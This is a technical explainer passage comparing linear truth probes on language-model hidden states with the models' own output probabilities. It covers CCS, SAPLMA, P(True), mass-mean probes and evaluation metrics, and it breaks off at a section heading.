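# Linear truth probes compared with language models' own output probabilities on factual statements

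## What is being compared when a probe is set against a model's output?

A linear truth probe is a simple classifier that sorts statements into true and false using the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes each statement. Researchers can also get a verdict more directly, by asking the model or by looking at the probabilities it gives to words. Since about 2022, they have often found the probe more accurate. For example, in *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), a language model put high probability on "yes" as the answer to "Is Sting a police officer?", while a linear probe on the same model's internals favoured "no".

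The probe-output gap is the probe's score minus the score of a named output measure, on the same statements and by the same metric. The gap can be large because the probe is good or because the output measure is poor, and the gap alone isn't enough to tell which.

### From a sentence to a hidden state

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" in experiments on LLaMA-2, a family of open models from Meta. The model splits the text into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. In this statement, each token is roughly a word, and the full stop is also a token. Each token becomes a vector (a list of numbers), which passes through a stack of layers. The 7-billion-parameter version has 32 layers and uses vectors with 4,096 entries.

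A layer doesn't replace the vector. It computes a correction, using the vectors at this position and at earlier ones, and adds it on. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the step as

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + F(h(ℓ)),

where h(ℓ) is the vector going into layer ℓ and F is whatever that layer computes. The vector at one layer and one token position is a hidden state, or activation. Eight tokens and 32 layers make about 250 hidden states for our short sentence, any of which a researcher could inspect. Many of them are useless for judging the statement. These models work from left to right, so the state over "Chicago" is the same whether the sentence goes on to end in "Canada" or in "Illinois".

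After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one set of weights for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all of them. At the full stop of our sentence, these are probabilities for the next token, such as a new line or the word "It", not the probability that Chicago is in Canada. To get that probability, a researcher has to write a text in which the next token depends on whether Chicago is in Canada, or use the hidden states.

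### The linear probe and its training

A linear probe takes a hidden state h and computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, w·h is the weighted sum of those entries, and the offset b is a single number added to that sum. The function sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If w·h + b is 0, then p = 0.5; a value of 2 gives 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations. If true statements lie further along it than false ones, it is a candidate for what the literature calls a truth direction.

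The usual way to find w and b is logistic regression. The researcher runs the model over some hundreds or thousands of statements with known labels (y = 1 for true, y = 0 for false), records the hidden state for each, and adjusts w and b to make the following sum over the statements as small as possible:

−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ].

Training the probe penalizes confident mistakes much more than hesitant ones and leaves the language model's weights unchanged. A variant called the mass-mean probe skips the fitting and uses the difference between the average activations for true and false statements as its direction. The classifier in Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), a forerunner of today's linear probes, was a small neural network with three hidden layers and therefore not linear.

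A probe's accuracy on its own training statements is uninformative, because a linear classifier with 4,096 weights and an offset can in general separate any 4,097 points perfectly, however they are labeled. Azaria and Mitchell's collection has 1,458 statements about cities, so a probe could fit them all even if they had been labeled true or false at random.

The test therefore has to use statements that were not in the probe's training data, and some ways of choosing them are stricter than others. Marks and Tegmark trained on a random 80% of a dataset and tested on the rest, which rules out memorization. But a probe could still pass by relying on something peculiar to sentences of the form "The city of X is in Y", since every test sentence has that form too. They therefore also tested each probe on entirely different datasets. Azaria and Mitchell trained on five topics and tested on a sixth,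 and repeated this for every topic. Even a test on a new topic can miss a weakness. *Truth is Universal* (2024) recounts that Azaria and Mitchell's training statements were all affirmative and that their classifier failed on statements containing a negation.

The best layer to probe has to be found by trial. Azaria and Mitchell expected the last layer to be taken up mostly with the next token and the early layers with low-level features of the text, so they tried five layers from the middle of the network to the end. In OPT-6.7b, an older Meta model, average accuracy ranged from 64% at the last layer to 71% at the twentieth of 32. Liu and colleagues found no substantial differences between layers in two other models of that period and used the last. If researchers try several layers and keep the best, they should base the choice on statements outside the test set, or the probe's score will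 be slightly inflated. *LUMOS* (2026) chooses the layer on a separate development set. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, compare layers by six-fold cross-validation, splitting the data into six parts and testing on each part once. The inflation may be tiny in practice. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, measured it at no more than 0.001 in their own experiment.

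There is some direct evidence about which token to probe. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B two example statements marked TRUE or FALSE, then the Chicago statement, then the words "This statement is:". They ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", saved its hidden states, and copied these one at a time into the Chicago run to see how far the answer moved towards TRUE. The answer moved when the copied state came from the city name, the end of the statement including its punctuation, or the end of the prompt. The states at the end of the statement seemed to summarize the whole claim, so for this model they used the layer 15 state over the closing punctuation mark. When they used the last word of the statement instead, the activations sometimes clustered by word, with true and false statements ending in "China" grouped together.

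Most probing work reads the model's activations at the end of the statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that nobody knows in advance which token carries the signal, and that the signal may not reach the final full stop intact. They also found that standard probes confidently classify words like "the" and "city" as true or false at the start of a sentence, before anything has been claimed. This makes it hard to treat a probe's score at an arbitrary token as a measure of truth.

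### What counts as the model's output

The crudest output measure is statement probability, the probability of the words themselves. The model gives a probability to "The", then to "city" after "The", and so on, and one multiplies them all:

P(statement) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × …

A false statement should contain a surprising word, such as "Canada", which lowers the product of the token probabilities. But every additional token also lowers the product, and so does every rare word. Azaria and Mitchell's dataset includes the true sentence "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", which could easily get a lower probability than the falsehood about Chicago just because few texts mention Oranjestad. Averaging the log probabilities over the tokens corrects for length but not for rare words.

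Azaria and Mitchell got around both problems by putting the statement X into two frames, "It is true that X" and "It is false that X". They computed the probability of the words of X in each frame and picked the frame where those words were more probable. The same words appear in both frames, so the effects of length and word frequency largely cancel.

A probe can also be compared with the model's stated verdict, the "true" or "false" or the "yes" or "no" it gives when asked. This is what a user sees, and it is a natural comparison for many purposes, but it is a coarse measurement because it reduces everything the model computed to one of two words. Some replies, however, contain no verdict. When Villuri and colleagues put 1,200 yes/no questions to a model with 8 billion parameters, 113 of its free-form replies contained neither "yes" nor "no". Experimenters can avoid this by forced choice,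 in which they consider only the two answer tokens and take the more probable one.

The true/false margin keeps what the verdict throws away. After a prompt such as "This statement is:", one takes

m = log P("TRUE") − log P("FALSE").

Under forced choice, the sign of m is the model's verdict. The size of m measures how far the model was from giving the opposite answer, so statements can be ranked even when they all get the same verdict.

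P(True) puts the same comparison on a scale from 0 to 1. It comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study by the AI company Anthropic of its own models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. Their prompt states a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False, and breaks off where the letter should come. The lettered options have a purpose. If the model has to produce an answer freely, its probability spreads over many wordings of the same thing ("Washington", "George Washington, the first US president"), whereas a letter has only one form. One then reads the probabilities of the two letters and normalises:

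P(True) = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)).

P(True) is P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)), which equals the sigmoid of the margin log P(A) − log P(B). The sigmoid is an increasing function, so for a given prompt P(True) and the margin put statements in the same order. If a paper reports that one of them ranks statements better than the other, the prompts must have differed.

Kadavath and colleagues first applied the procedure to answers from existing multiple-choice tests, then to answers the model had generated. The second task was harder because a model already assigns relatively high probability to the answers it generates. With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was mostly near 50%. Comparisons with truth probes usually use statements the model did not write, so the results for self-generated answers do not directly apply to them.

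Every measure that involves asking the model a question also has a few-shot version, in which the prompt begins with worked examples. Azaria and Mitchell used three or five labelled statements from the topic under test, and Haller and colleagues used six. Marks and Tegmark varied the number of examples, drew several sets and kept the prompts that worked best. They also set the cut-off so that half of the statements were classified as true, which guards against a model's bias towards one answer. Few-shot examples narrow the gap in labelled data between the two methods, since a probe has typically been trained on hundreds of labels and a question without examples provides none. Liu and colleagues note this gap in their own results, where the probes had a full training set and the model had no examples.

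### Accuracy, AUROC and calibration

Accuracy is the share of statements that a method labels correctly. Computing it requires a threshold, the score above which a statement counts as true. The margin's threshold is zero unless someone adjusts it, while a probe's threshold is learned in training along with b.

AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Suppose two true statements have margins of 3.0 and 1.5, and two false ones have margins of 0.9 and 0.2. All four margins are above zero, so all four count as "true" answers and the model's accuracy is 50%. But both true statements score above both false ones, so the AUROC is 1.

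Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and the frequency of being right: of the statements that get a 70% chance of being true, about 70% should be true. Kadavath and colleagues measure it by sorting the predictions into ten bins of equal size and averaging the difference between predicted and actual frequency across the bins. A method can rank perfectly and be badly calibrated. The same study found that models trained further on human feedback were far too extreme in their probabilities, and that dividing all their logits by 2.5 largely fixed it. In a two-way choice such a division shrinks every margin by the same factor. The order of the statements stays as it was, and so does the AUROC. (A third measure, the Brier score, is the mean squared error of the probabilities and so responds to ranking and calibration together.)

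The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so a probe's p can look like a probability without being one. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a score of 0.5 may mean that the model's internal evidence is evenly balanced, or only that the probe can't classify the statement.

Mixing these metrics can greatly change the apparent gap between a probe and a model's output. Villuri and colleagues tested a model with 0.6 billion parameters on whether a conclusion follows from given premises (a question of logic, where most of this literature deals with facts). The model answered "yes" every time, which is 50% accuracy on a balanced set. The probe had an accuracy of 90% and an AUROC of 0.96, and the model's own margin had an AUROC of 0.89. The probe therefore beats the model's stated verdict by 40 percentage points in accuracy and its margin by about 0.08 in AUROC. Both comparisons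 are legitimate, though they address different questions. Comparing the probe's AUROC of 0.96 with the verdict's accuracy of 50% is not legitimate, because AUROC and accuracy are different measures and the difference between them has no meaning.

### Two linear readings of the same network

The margin has a simple form in terms of hidden states. Write h for the last hidden state after its final rescaling, and u(TRUE) and u(FALSE) for the weights that the unembedding matrix holds for the two answer tokens. The logit of "TRUE" is u(TRUE)·h, and likewise for "FALSE". Softmax divides both by the same sum, which cancels when we take the difference of the logs. What remains is

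m = (u(TRUE) − u(FALSE))·h = u·h,

as Villuri and colleagues note. This is a linear probe. It has a weight for every entry of the hidden state, just as w·h + b does, and its offset happens to be zero. So when a probe beats the margin, a trained linear reading has beaten a linear reading that was already part of the model, and we should want to know why.

Under forced choice, the verdict depends only on the margin m, which depends only on the hidden state h, so the verdict can lose information about truth that is in h but can't add any. The best possible classifier using h will therefore do at least as well as the best possible classifier using m. A real probe trained on limited data may fall short of this, but some gap in the probe's favour is expected in any network. The size and source of the gap are more interesting than its existence.

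The probe and the model's output can differ for several reasons. The output direction u was shaped by training on ordinary text, where "true" and "false" have many uses besides grading factual claims, while the probe direction w was fitted to labels for the task itself. The probe also has a fitted offset, which affects accuracy but not AUROC. It usually uses activations from an earlier layer, and often from a different text. Marks and Tegmark took their activations from the bare statement, with no question after it, whereas the output margin exists only once the prompt has asked for a verdict.

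One can partly separate the effect of the layer a probe reads from the effect of the truth labels it is trained on. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, applies the unembedding matrix directly to a hidden state from a middle layer, as though the later layers did nothing. It works on some models and gives nonsense on others, partly because different layers store the same information in different ways. Belrose and colleagues therefore trained a linear translation (with an offset) for each layer to reproduce the model's own final output, without using truth labels. A margin computed through such a translation comes from the same depth as a typical probe but involves no training on what is true. If it matched the probe's accuracy, the choice of layer would explain the gap between the probe and the model's output. If it fell well short, the labels would be the more likely explanation.

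## How large was the gap in the first experiments?

The first published gaps were about 4 percentage points for a linear probe trained without labels and about 15 for a small neural network trained on thousands of labels. Both figures come from models released before 2023 and depend heavily on which output measure the researchers used as the baseline.

### A probe trained without labels

The smaller figure comes from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), which introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS was designed to work even on questions where nobody can supply correct labels, so it trains a linear probe using the rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

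CCS starts from yes/no questions such as "Are cats mammals?". The researcher writes out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", to form a contrast pair. One of the two texts is true, though the researcher needn't know which. The model processes both, and the researcher records the hidden state at the last token of each. The states differ because one text is true and the other false, but also because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove the effect of the word itself, the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state.

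The probe then gives the "Yes" text a probability p⁺ of being true and the "No" text a probability p⁻. Training makes the following sum as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term, the confidence loss, pushes the smaller probability towards 0. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the total loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 when both are 0.5. The probe's final probability for "yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in the first case.

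This loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways on the test set and kept the better result, so its reported accuracy could not fall below 50%.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" compared its linear probe, CCS, with zero-shot answers, meaning the answer to which the model gives the higher probability when the prompt contains no examples. Averaged over ten datasets, the zero-shot answers were right 62.8% of the time. Some models favoured one answer, so the paper also tested a calibrated version, in which the threshold was moved until each answer came up equally often. This version was right 67.2% of the time, and CCS 71.2%. The 4-point gap in the abstract is between CCS and the calibrated answers; the gap between CCS and the raw answers is 8.4 points.

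The average covers five of the six models mentioned in the abstract. The researchers left out T0 because its training data included nine of the ten datasets. The gain varied widely across the other five models. It was 12.7 points for T5, 5.7 for GPT-J, about 2 each for DeBERTa and UnifiedQA, and −2.2 for RoBERTa. Without T5, the average gain would be under 2 points.

Training with labels made a much bigger difference. An ordinary logistic regression on the same hidden states reached 83.7%, 16.5 points above the calibrated answers, and Burns and colleagues treated it as a ceiling. However, few of these tasks test factual knowledge. They include judging whether a film review is positive, sorting news by topic and choosing the more likely continuation of a story, so a "true" text was often simply one paired with the right answer.

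In one experiment, the researchers tried to make models' outputs diverge from their hidden states by starting the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions. These had little effect on most models, but the calibrated accuracy of UnifiedQA's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on hidden states from the encoder, which processes the question, went from 82.1% to 83.8%. On hidden states from the decoder, which writes the answer, it fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. Correctly answered questions at the start of the prompt had a similar effect, and Burns and colleagues concede that the prompt may have been unusual for the model. The encoder result is therefore weak evidence that the model still "knew" the right answers while giving wrong ones.

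Later work found that CCS depends less on logical consistency than its name implies. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed one term of the loss at a time, using Llama-2-7b and five datasets on which CCS does well. Average accuracy stayed between 81% and 100% with only the confidence term, but fell to between 60% and 70% with only the consistency term. They argue that the confidence term steers the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, and that truth is often one of these directions in a well-built set of contrast pairs.

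*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues that CCS can go wrong because the most prominent difference left after removing the one between "Yes" and "No" may not be knowledge. Schouten and Bloem's results on Llama-2-7b fit this objection. When they probed the answer token, CCS was 99% to 100% accurate on locations of cities, Spanish translations and comparisons of numbers. It was only 59% accurate on a test of cause and effect and 54% on whether one sentence follows from another, and both results changed with the random starting point of the training.

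### A classifier trained on 6,084 statements

Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), on labeled factual statements. Because SAPLMA isn't linear, its results don't show that a linear probe would do as well.

The researchers wrote 6,084 statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five, they filled in sentence templates from tables. True statements used the value from the correct row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1"), and false ones used a value from another row chosen at random ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). For the scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and their opposites. Two people checked these, and the researchers dropped the 48 that either checker questioned.

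Azaria and Mitchell took the output measures from OPT-6.7b. When they asked the model directly whether a statement was true, without giving examples, its accuracy never exceeded 52%. With three or five labelled examples in the prompt, the model still favoured "true", so they divided its probability for "true" by its probability for "false" and counted a statement as true if this ratio was above average. The examples were on the same topic as the test statement, an advantage the classifier didn't have. The third measure compared "It is true that X" with "It is false that X".

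Accuracy on OPT-6.7b, in per cent, with the gap in percentage points:

| Topic | Classifier, layer 20 | Three examples in prompt | "It is true that X" | Gap over the better output measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.3 | 54.1 | 52.3 | 27 |
| Inventions | 72.7 | 48.0 | 50.7 | 22 |
| Chemical elements | 62.0 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 5 |
| Animals | 60.6 | 56.5 | 48.5 | 4 |
| Companies | 81.2 | 55.4 | 68.8 | 12 |
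| Scientific facts | 68.2 | 51.6 | 58.4 | 10 |
| Average | 71.0 | 53.7 | 55.9 | 15 |

Five examples in the prompt did no better than three. On average, the classifier was 17 points ahead of few-shot prompting and 15 ahead of the two frames, but the lead ranged from 4 points on animals to 27 on cities. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that OPT's training text covered cities and companies far better than animals and elements, but they did not test this.

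Two checks make it less likely that the classifier merely exploited the wording. The researchers trained an identical classifier on sentence representations from BERT, an older and smaller Google model, and it reached only 54% accuracy. They also trained the classifier on OPT's hidden states with shuffled labels. Its accuracy on its own training statements was 62.5% with the shuffled labels and 86.4% with the real ones, so it was not simply memorizing the statements in its five passes over the data.

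The output measures are the less reliable side of this comparison. Few-shot prompting was barely more accurate than chance, and OPT was trained to continue text rather than answer questions, so a better prompt might have closed part of the gap.

Azaria and Mitchell compared their gain of nearly 20 points over zero-shot prompting with the 4-point gain of CCS. That comparison is unfair to CCS, which used no labels and was tested on different models and tasks. The logistic regression of Burns and colleagues is a closer match because it also used labels, and it beat the calibrated answers by 16.5 points. In two quite different experiments, then, classifiers trained with labels had an advantage of around 15 points for models of that generation.

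The classifier did even better on Llama-2-7b, averaging 83% at layer 16, with results ranging from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. The paper's tables contain no output measure for Llama-2-7b, so they don't show the gap for that model. Subtracting the 54% that few-shot prompting scored on OPT would give 29 points, but it would count Llama's superiority over OPT as an advantage of probing.

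Haller and colleagues made a proper comparison on these statements in 2025 with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A linear probe, a classifier of Azaria and Mitchell's design, and P(True) with six examples in the prompt each reached an AUROC of at least 0.96. The training and test data mixed the topics, which is easier for the probes than an unseen topic. Even with that advantage, the probes outscored P(True) by 0.04 at most.

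### Long true sentences and short false ones

Azaria and Mitchell based their case against plain statement probability on some examples and did not test it on their whole dataset. For each example, they list the probability from OPT beside the output of their classifier at layer 28. OPT gives "H2O is water, which is essential for humans" a probability of 6.64 × 10⁻¹⁶ and "Humans don't need water" a probability of 2.65 × 10⁻¹⁰, which makes the false sentence about 400,000 times more probable. The false sentence is much shorter, so fewer word probabilities are multiplied together. The classifier gives the true sentence 0.90 and the false one 0.03.

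Besides length, a sentence's probability also depends on how often people write it and how it is spelled. The false sentence "The Earth is flat" gets the highest probability on the list, presumably because people have written it so often. The true sentence "Jennifer Aniston is a female person" is less probable than the false "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress", since hardly anyone would write the true one. A misspelling ("Kevin Duarnt is a basketball player") lowers the probability of a true sentence by a factor of more than 10¹¹, though the classifier still gives the misspelled version 0.71.

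The list has 17 statements, ten true and seven false. The AUROC calculated from the published values is 0.97 for the classifier and 0.24 for statement probability. The second figure is well below chance because OPT tended to assign lower probabilities to the true statements than to the false ones. The researchers chose the statements to illustrate a point, so an ordinary dataset is unlikely to give a value as low as 0.24.

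Statement probability works better for comparing two nearly identical sentences. OPT gives "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" about 60 times the probability of the same sentence with "baseball". Azaria and Mitchell accept this use, but when they compared two frames around the same statement, accuracy averaged only 56%. Length and word frequency therefore can't fully explain why OPT's probabilities did so badly.

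### Why a model may write what it can recognize as false

Azaria and Mitchell give three reasons why a model would generate false statements even if its hidden states separate them from true ones.

A model writes one token at a time and can't change earlier ones. "Pluto is the smallest" is a plausible opening, because Pluto used to count as the smallest planet, but there are few true ways to finish the sentence. GPT-4 finished it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. Similarly, a model that has written that the town of Tiztoutine is in "the republic of" can no longer name the right country, because Tiztoutine is in Morocco, which is a kingdom.

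A truth may also have many possible wordings while a falsehood has only one. The true wordings then split their probability, so the false wording can be more probable than any one of them.

Lastly, most systems pick each token at random according to the probabilities instead of always choosing the most probable one, so they sometimes pick a token that makes the sentence false.

All three are reasons a model might write a false sentence that it could later identify as false. They don't explain the gap in the table above, where OPT did so poorly even though it only had to judge a finished sentence with a single word and the researchers looked directly at the probabilities.

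The researchers also tested sentences that OPT had written. They gave it a true statement, let it write the next one, and kept 245 that made a factual claim. OPT always chose the most probable token, so random sampling did not cause its errors. Three people checked the statements on the web and judged 48.6% of them true. The classifier, now trained on all six topics, reached 64% accuracy at its best layer. Few-shot prompting reached 50% to 51%, and a badly placed threshold was not the cause, since its AUROC was only 0.48.

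A badly placed threshold lowered the classifier's accuracy, and it labelled about 70% of the sentences true. Its AUROC at the best layer was 0.76. Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the sentences to reset the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.88, which raised accuracy on the rest to 71%. This requires about 70 labelled examples of the same kind of sentence being tested. The best layer also changed from the 20th to the 28th, which they could not explain. Someone who chose layer 20 based on the earlier results would have got 60% accuracy, or 66% with a new threshold.

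They then asked the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to mark each of the 245 statements true or false, and it was right on 84.4%. GPT-4 is a far stronger model than OPT, so this result doesn't measure the gap between a probe on OPT and OPT's own outputs, and it has no bearing on what OPT's hidden states contain. But anyone who only wanted to catch OPT's mistakes in 2023 would have done better to ask GPT-4.

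### The same test with more plausible falsehoods

In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) closely reproduced the original results. They retrained the classifier 20 times for each layer and got 71.1% on OPT and 82.8% on Llama-2-7b, within 0.2 points of the published averages. Their few-shot and "It is true that X" figures for OPT were also almost the same as the originals.

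They objected to the old dataset's use of random substitution, which produces falsehoods that no language model would be likely to write, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". They therefore built a new dataset for each model. For every true statement, they tried all the other values in the table and computed the perplexity of each resulting sentence, which is low when the model assigns the tokens high probability on average. They kept a fact only if the true version was among the 10% of versions with the lowest perplexity, which they took as a sign that the model had learned it. The false version then had to have a perplexity less than 1.1 times that of the true one. For example, the crocodile's false habitat was "various" in the old dataset and is "grassland/savanna" in the new one for Llama-2-7b.

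This left about 1,600 statements per model on five topics, without the scientific facts. The fair comparison is with the same five topics in the old dataset, where the reproduced classifier averaged 83% on Llama-2-7b and 72% on OPT, at the best layer for each. On the new statements, the classifier trained on the old ones averaged 74% and 65%. Training on the new statements instead made little difference (77% and 64%). For Llama, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 92% to 89% on cities, but from 79% to 58% on animals, on a set of only 116 statements.

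The classifier thus scored 7 to 9 points lower when the falsehoods were more plausible, but stayed well above chance. Since the false statements often had lower perplexity than the true ones, Servedio and colleagues conclude that hidden states hold information about truth that isn't evident from the model's probabilities. This conclusion is fair for the probability of the statement itself. But they had selected the falsehoods for low perplexity, so statement probability was bound to fail on them, and they did not ask the models about the new statements.

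Accuracy fell much further on statements that the models wrote. Servedio and colleagues had each model answer every question from TriviaQA, a set of questions from quiz websites, ten times in a full sentence. They used GPT-4o mini to compare the answers with the official ones, and kept only the questions that a model got right about half the time. This left roughly 5,000 statements for each model. They trained the classifier on 13 of the 14 quiz sites and tested it on the other. At the best layer, accuracy averaged 59% on Llama-2-7b and 58% on OPT, and tuning the threshold did not meaningfully improve this. Accuracy was close to 50% on similar sets built from TruthfulQA, which collects common misconceptions, and SQuAD 2.0, which has questions about encyclopedia articles.

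The classifier's individual scores seem to have depended as much on wording as on truth. For Llama-2-7b, it gave 0.79 to the true sentence "Roquefort cheese is made from sheep's milk" and 0.85 to the false version with "cow's". When the true sentence was reworded to begin with "The milk of sheep", it scored 0.49 and counted as false.

The 59% is probably too low for model-written text in general, because Servedio and colleagues chose only questions that a model sometimes answered correctly and sometimes got wrong. They assumed that such a model has learned the fact and sometimes hallucinates. But a model that guesses between two likely answers would produce the same mixture, and its hidden states may then contain no answer to find. The figure for OPT's 245 sentences, which were not selected this way, was 64%.

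There is also no measure of the model's own answers on any of the new datasets. Few-shot prompting might have stayed near 50% on the quiz statements, leaving a gap of 8 or 9 points, or it might have matched the classifier. The classifier's accuracy fell on harder statements, but we don't know whether its lead over the model's own answers also shrank.

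## Is there a linear truth direction, and is it more than sentence probability?

Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was a neural network, and it failed on statements containing "not", so it may have learned something that only correlated with truth in its training sentences. Marks and Tegmark studied the question with linear probes and simpler statements. They first tested two 13-billion-parameter models in 2023, and their 2024 revision covers LLaMA-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They found directions that separate true statements from false ones, still work on very different statements, and change a model's answers when added to its activations. Sentence probability can't explain the probes' accuracy, though it may explain part of the change in answers.

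### Simple statements and their opposites

The main datasets contain statements that are uncontroversial, unambiguous and easy enough for the models:

| Dataset | Example | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of Baghdad is in China" (false) | 1,496 |
| Negated cities | "The city of Baghdad is not in China" (true) | 1,496 |
| Spanish translations | "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" (false) | 354 |
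| Negated translations | "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'" (true) | 354 |
| Larger than | "Seventy-six is larger than fifty-five" (true) | 1,980 |
| Smaller than | "Seventy-six is smaller than fifty-five" (false) | 1,980 |
| Both-and | "It is the case both that…" with two city statements | 1,500 |
| Either-or | "It is the case either that…" with two city statements | 1,500 |

Marks and Tegmark removed some obvious shortcuts. Each city appears once with the right country and once with a wrong one, and they drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country was the right answer. Otherwise, a probe could have learned that statements ending in "China" are usually true. In the both-and statements, each half is independently true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the whole statement is true half the time.

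They also tested on three messier collections: 1,200 of Azaria and Mitchell's statements about companies, 4,450 claims written by GPT-3 and rated by people (CommonClaim), and 31,960 statements from a set of factual associations (CounterFact). Some of these have doubtful labels. For example, "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" is labeled true in CommonClaim.

Marks and Tegmark ran an earlier version of the experiment in which they copied hidden states between runs about Toronto and Chicago. It used LLaMA-13B and Spanish words, and it gives more detail about the states that affected the answer. Some were at the end of the statement, in layers 7 to 13. Others were at the end of the prompt and already contained the answer, since applying the unembedding matrix directly to them gave "true", "True" and "TRUE" as the top tokens. Marks and Tegmark suspect that the model works out whether the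 statement is true at the end of the statement, and only later prepares an answer.

### Directions that agree and directions that clash

The first evidence of a truth direction came from principal component analysis, which uses no labels and finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. In LLaMA-13B, the first two such directions were enough to separate true from false statements in the simple datasets. After Marks and Tegmark removed the top few directions, a linear probe could find almost no information about truth in what remained. This clean separation depends on the statements being uniform. The statements about companies, for example, fell into three clusters, one for each sentence template.

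But the direction from false to true differed between datasets. The directions for cities and negated cities were roughly perpendicular, and those for "larger than" and "smaller than" were almost opposite.

A second property that goes along with truth in one dataset and against it in the other could explain both patterns. Suppose that being true shifts an activation by a vector t, and that the association between a city and a country shifts it by a vector a. Baghdad goes with Iraq whether or not the sentence contains "not". Among affirmative statements, the true ones have this association and the false ones lack it, so the difference between true and false is t + a. Among negated statements it is t − a. The dot product of the two differences is

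(t + a)·(t − a) = |t|² − |a|².

If t and a are equally long, the directions t + a and t − a are perpendicular, as they were for cities. If a is much longer, they are nearly opposite, as they were for the numbers, where a might represent the first number being larger. Training on equal amounts of both kinds of statement averages t + a and t − a, which leaves only t.

Marks and Tegmark call this account misalignment from correlational inconsistency. They set it against two rivals. Perhaps the models have no truth direction at all, only various properties that each coincide with truth on some dataset. Or perhaps they represent the truth of negations, comparisons and other kinds of statement separately. The order in which the directions appeared in LLaMA-13B fits the first account. At layer 6, the activations did not separate true from false. At layer 8, the directions for cities and negated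 cities looked opposite, as they would if only the association were present, and by layer 10 they were perpendicular. (*Truth is Universal* later described negation with two directions.)

### Why the most accurate probe may point the wrong way

The mass-mean probe uses the direction

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ is the average activation of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones. Its score for an activation h is sigmoid(θ·h). Marks and Tegmark introduced it because logistic regression looks for the best boundary between true and false, and the best boundary may not be at right angles to the truth direction.

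An example with two-entry activations shows how this can happen. Let

h = t(1, 0) + f(1, 1),

where t is now a number, 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The number f stands for an unrelated property, such as formality, that varies around 0 with a variance of 1. The truth direction is (1, 0) by construction. Since f averages out, μ⁺ = (1, 0), μ⁻ = (−1, 0) and θ = (2, 0), which is the right direction. As a classifier, however, it makes mistakes. The first entry of h is t + f, so a true statement with f = −2 has a first entry of −1 and counts as false.

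Logistic regression avoids these mistakes by choosing weights close to (1, −1). The weighted sum is then (t + f) − f = t, which is always correct. But (1, −1) is 45 degrees away from the truth direction, so adding it to the activation of a false statement to make the statement look true would also change f.

The mass-mean probe can make the same correction. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting μ⁺ from the true ones and μ⁻ from the false ones. It describes how activations vary for reasons other than truth. The corrected probe is

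p = sigmoid(θᵀΣ⁻¹h).

If each entry in the example also has independent noise with variance 0.1, then Σ has 1.1 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Σ⁻¹θ is then proportional to (1.1, −1), which is nearly the direction logistic regression gave.

This agreement holds more generally. Suppose the activations for true and false statements are normally distributed with means θ/2 and −θ/2 and the same covariance Σ. The logarithm of the ratio of the true density to the false density at h is then θᵀΣ⁻¹h, so with equal numbers of true and false statements the corrected probe gives the exact probability that a statement is true. Logistic regression with unlimited data would learn the same weights. The corrected direction is the linear discriminant that the statistician R. A. Fisher described in 1936.

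Marks and Tegmark used the corrected probe on held-out statements from the training dataset, and plain θ on all other datasets, where the unrelated properties may vary differently. Plain θ was less accurate than logistic regression on the 7B model and about as accurate on the 13B and 70B models. It was better than logistic regression at changing the model's answers, as described below.

### Transfer between datasets, and how far wording alone goes

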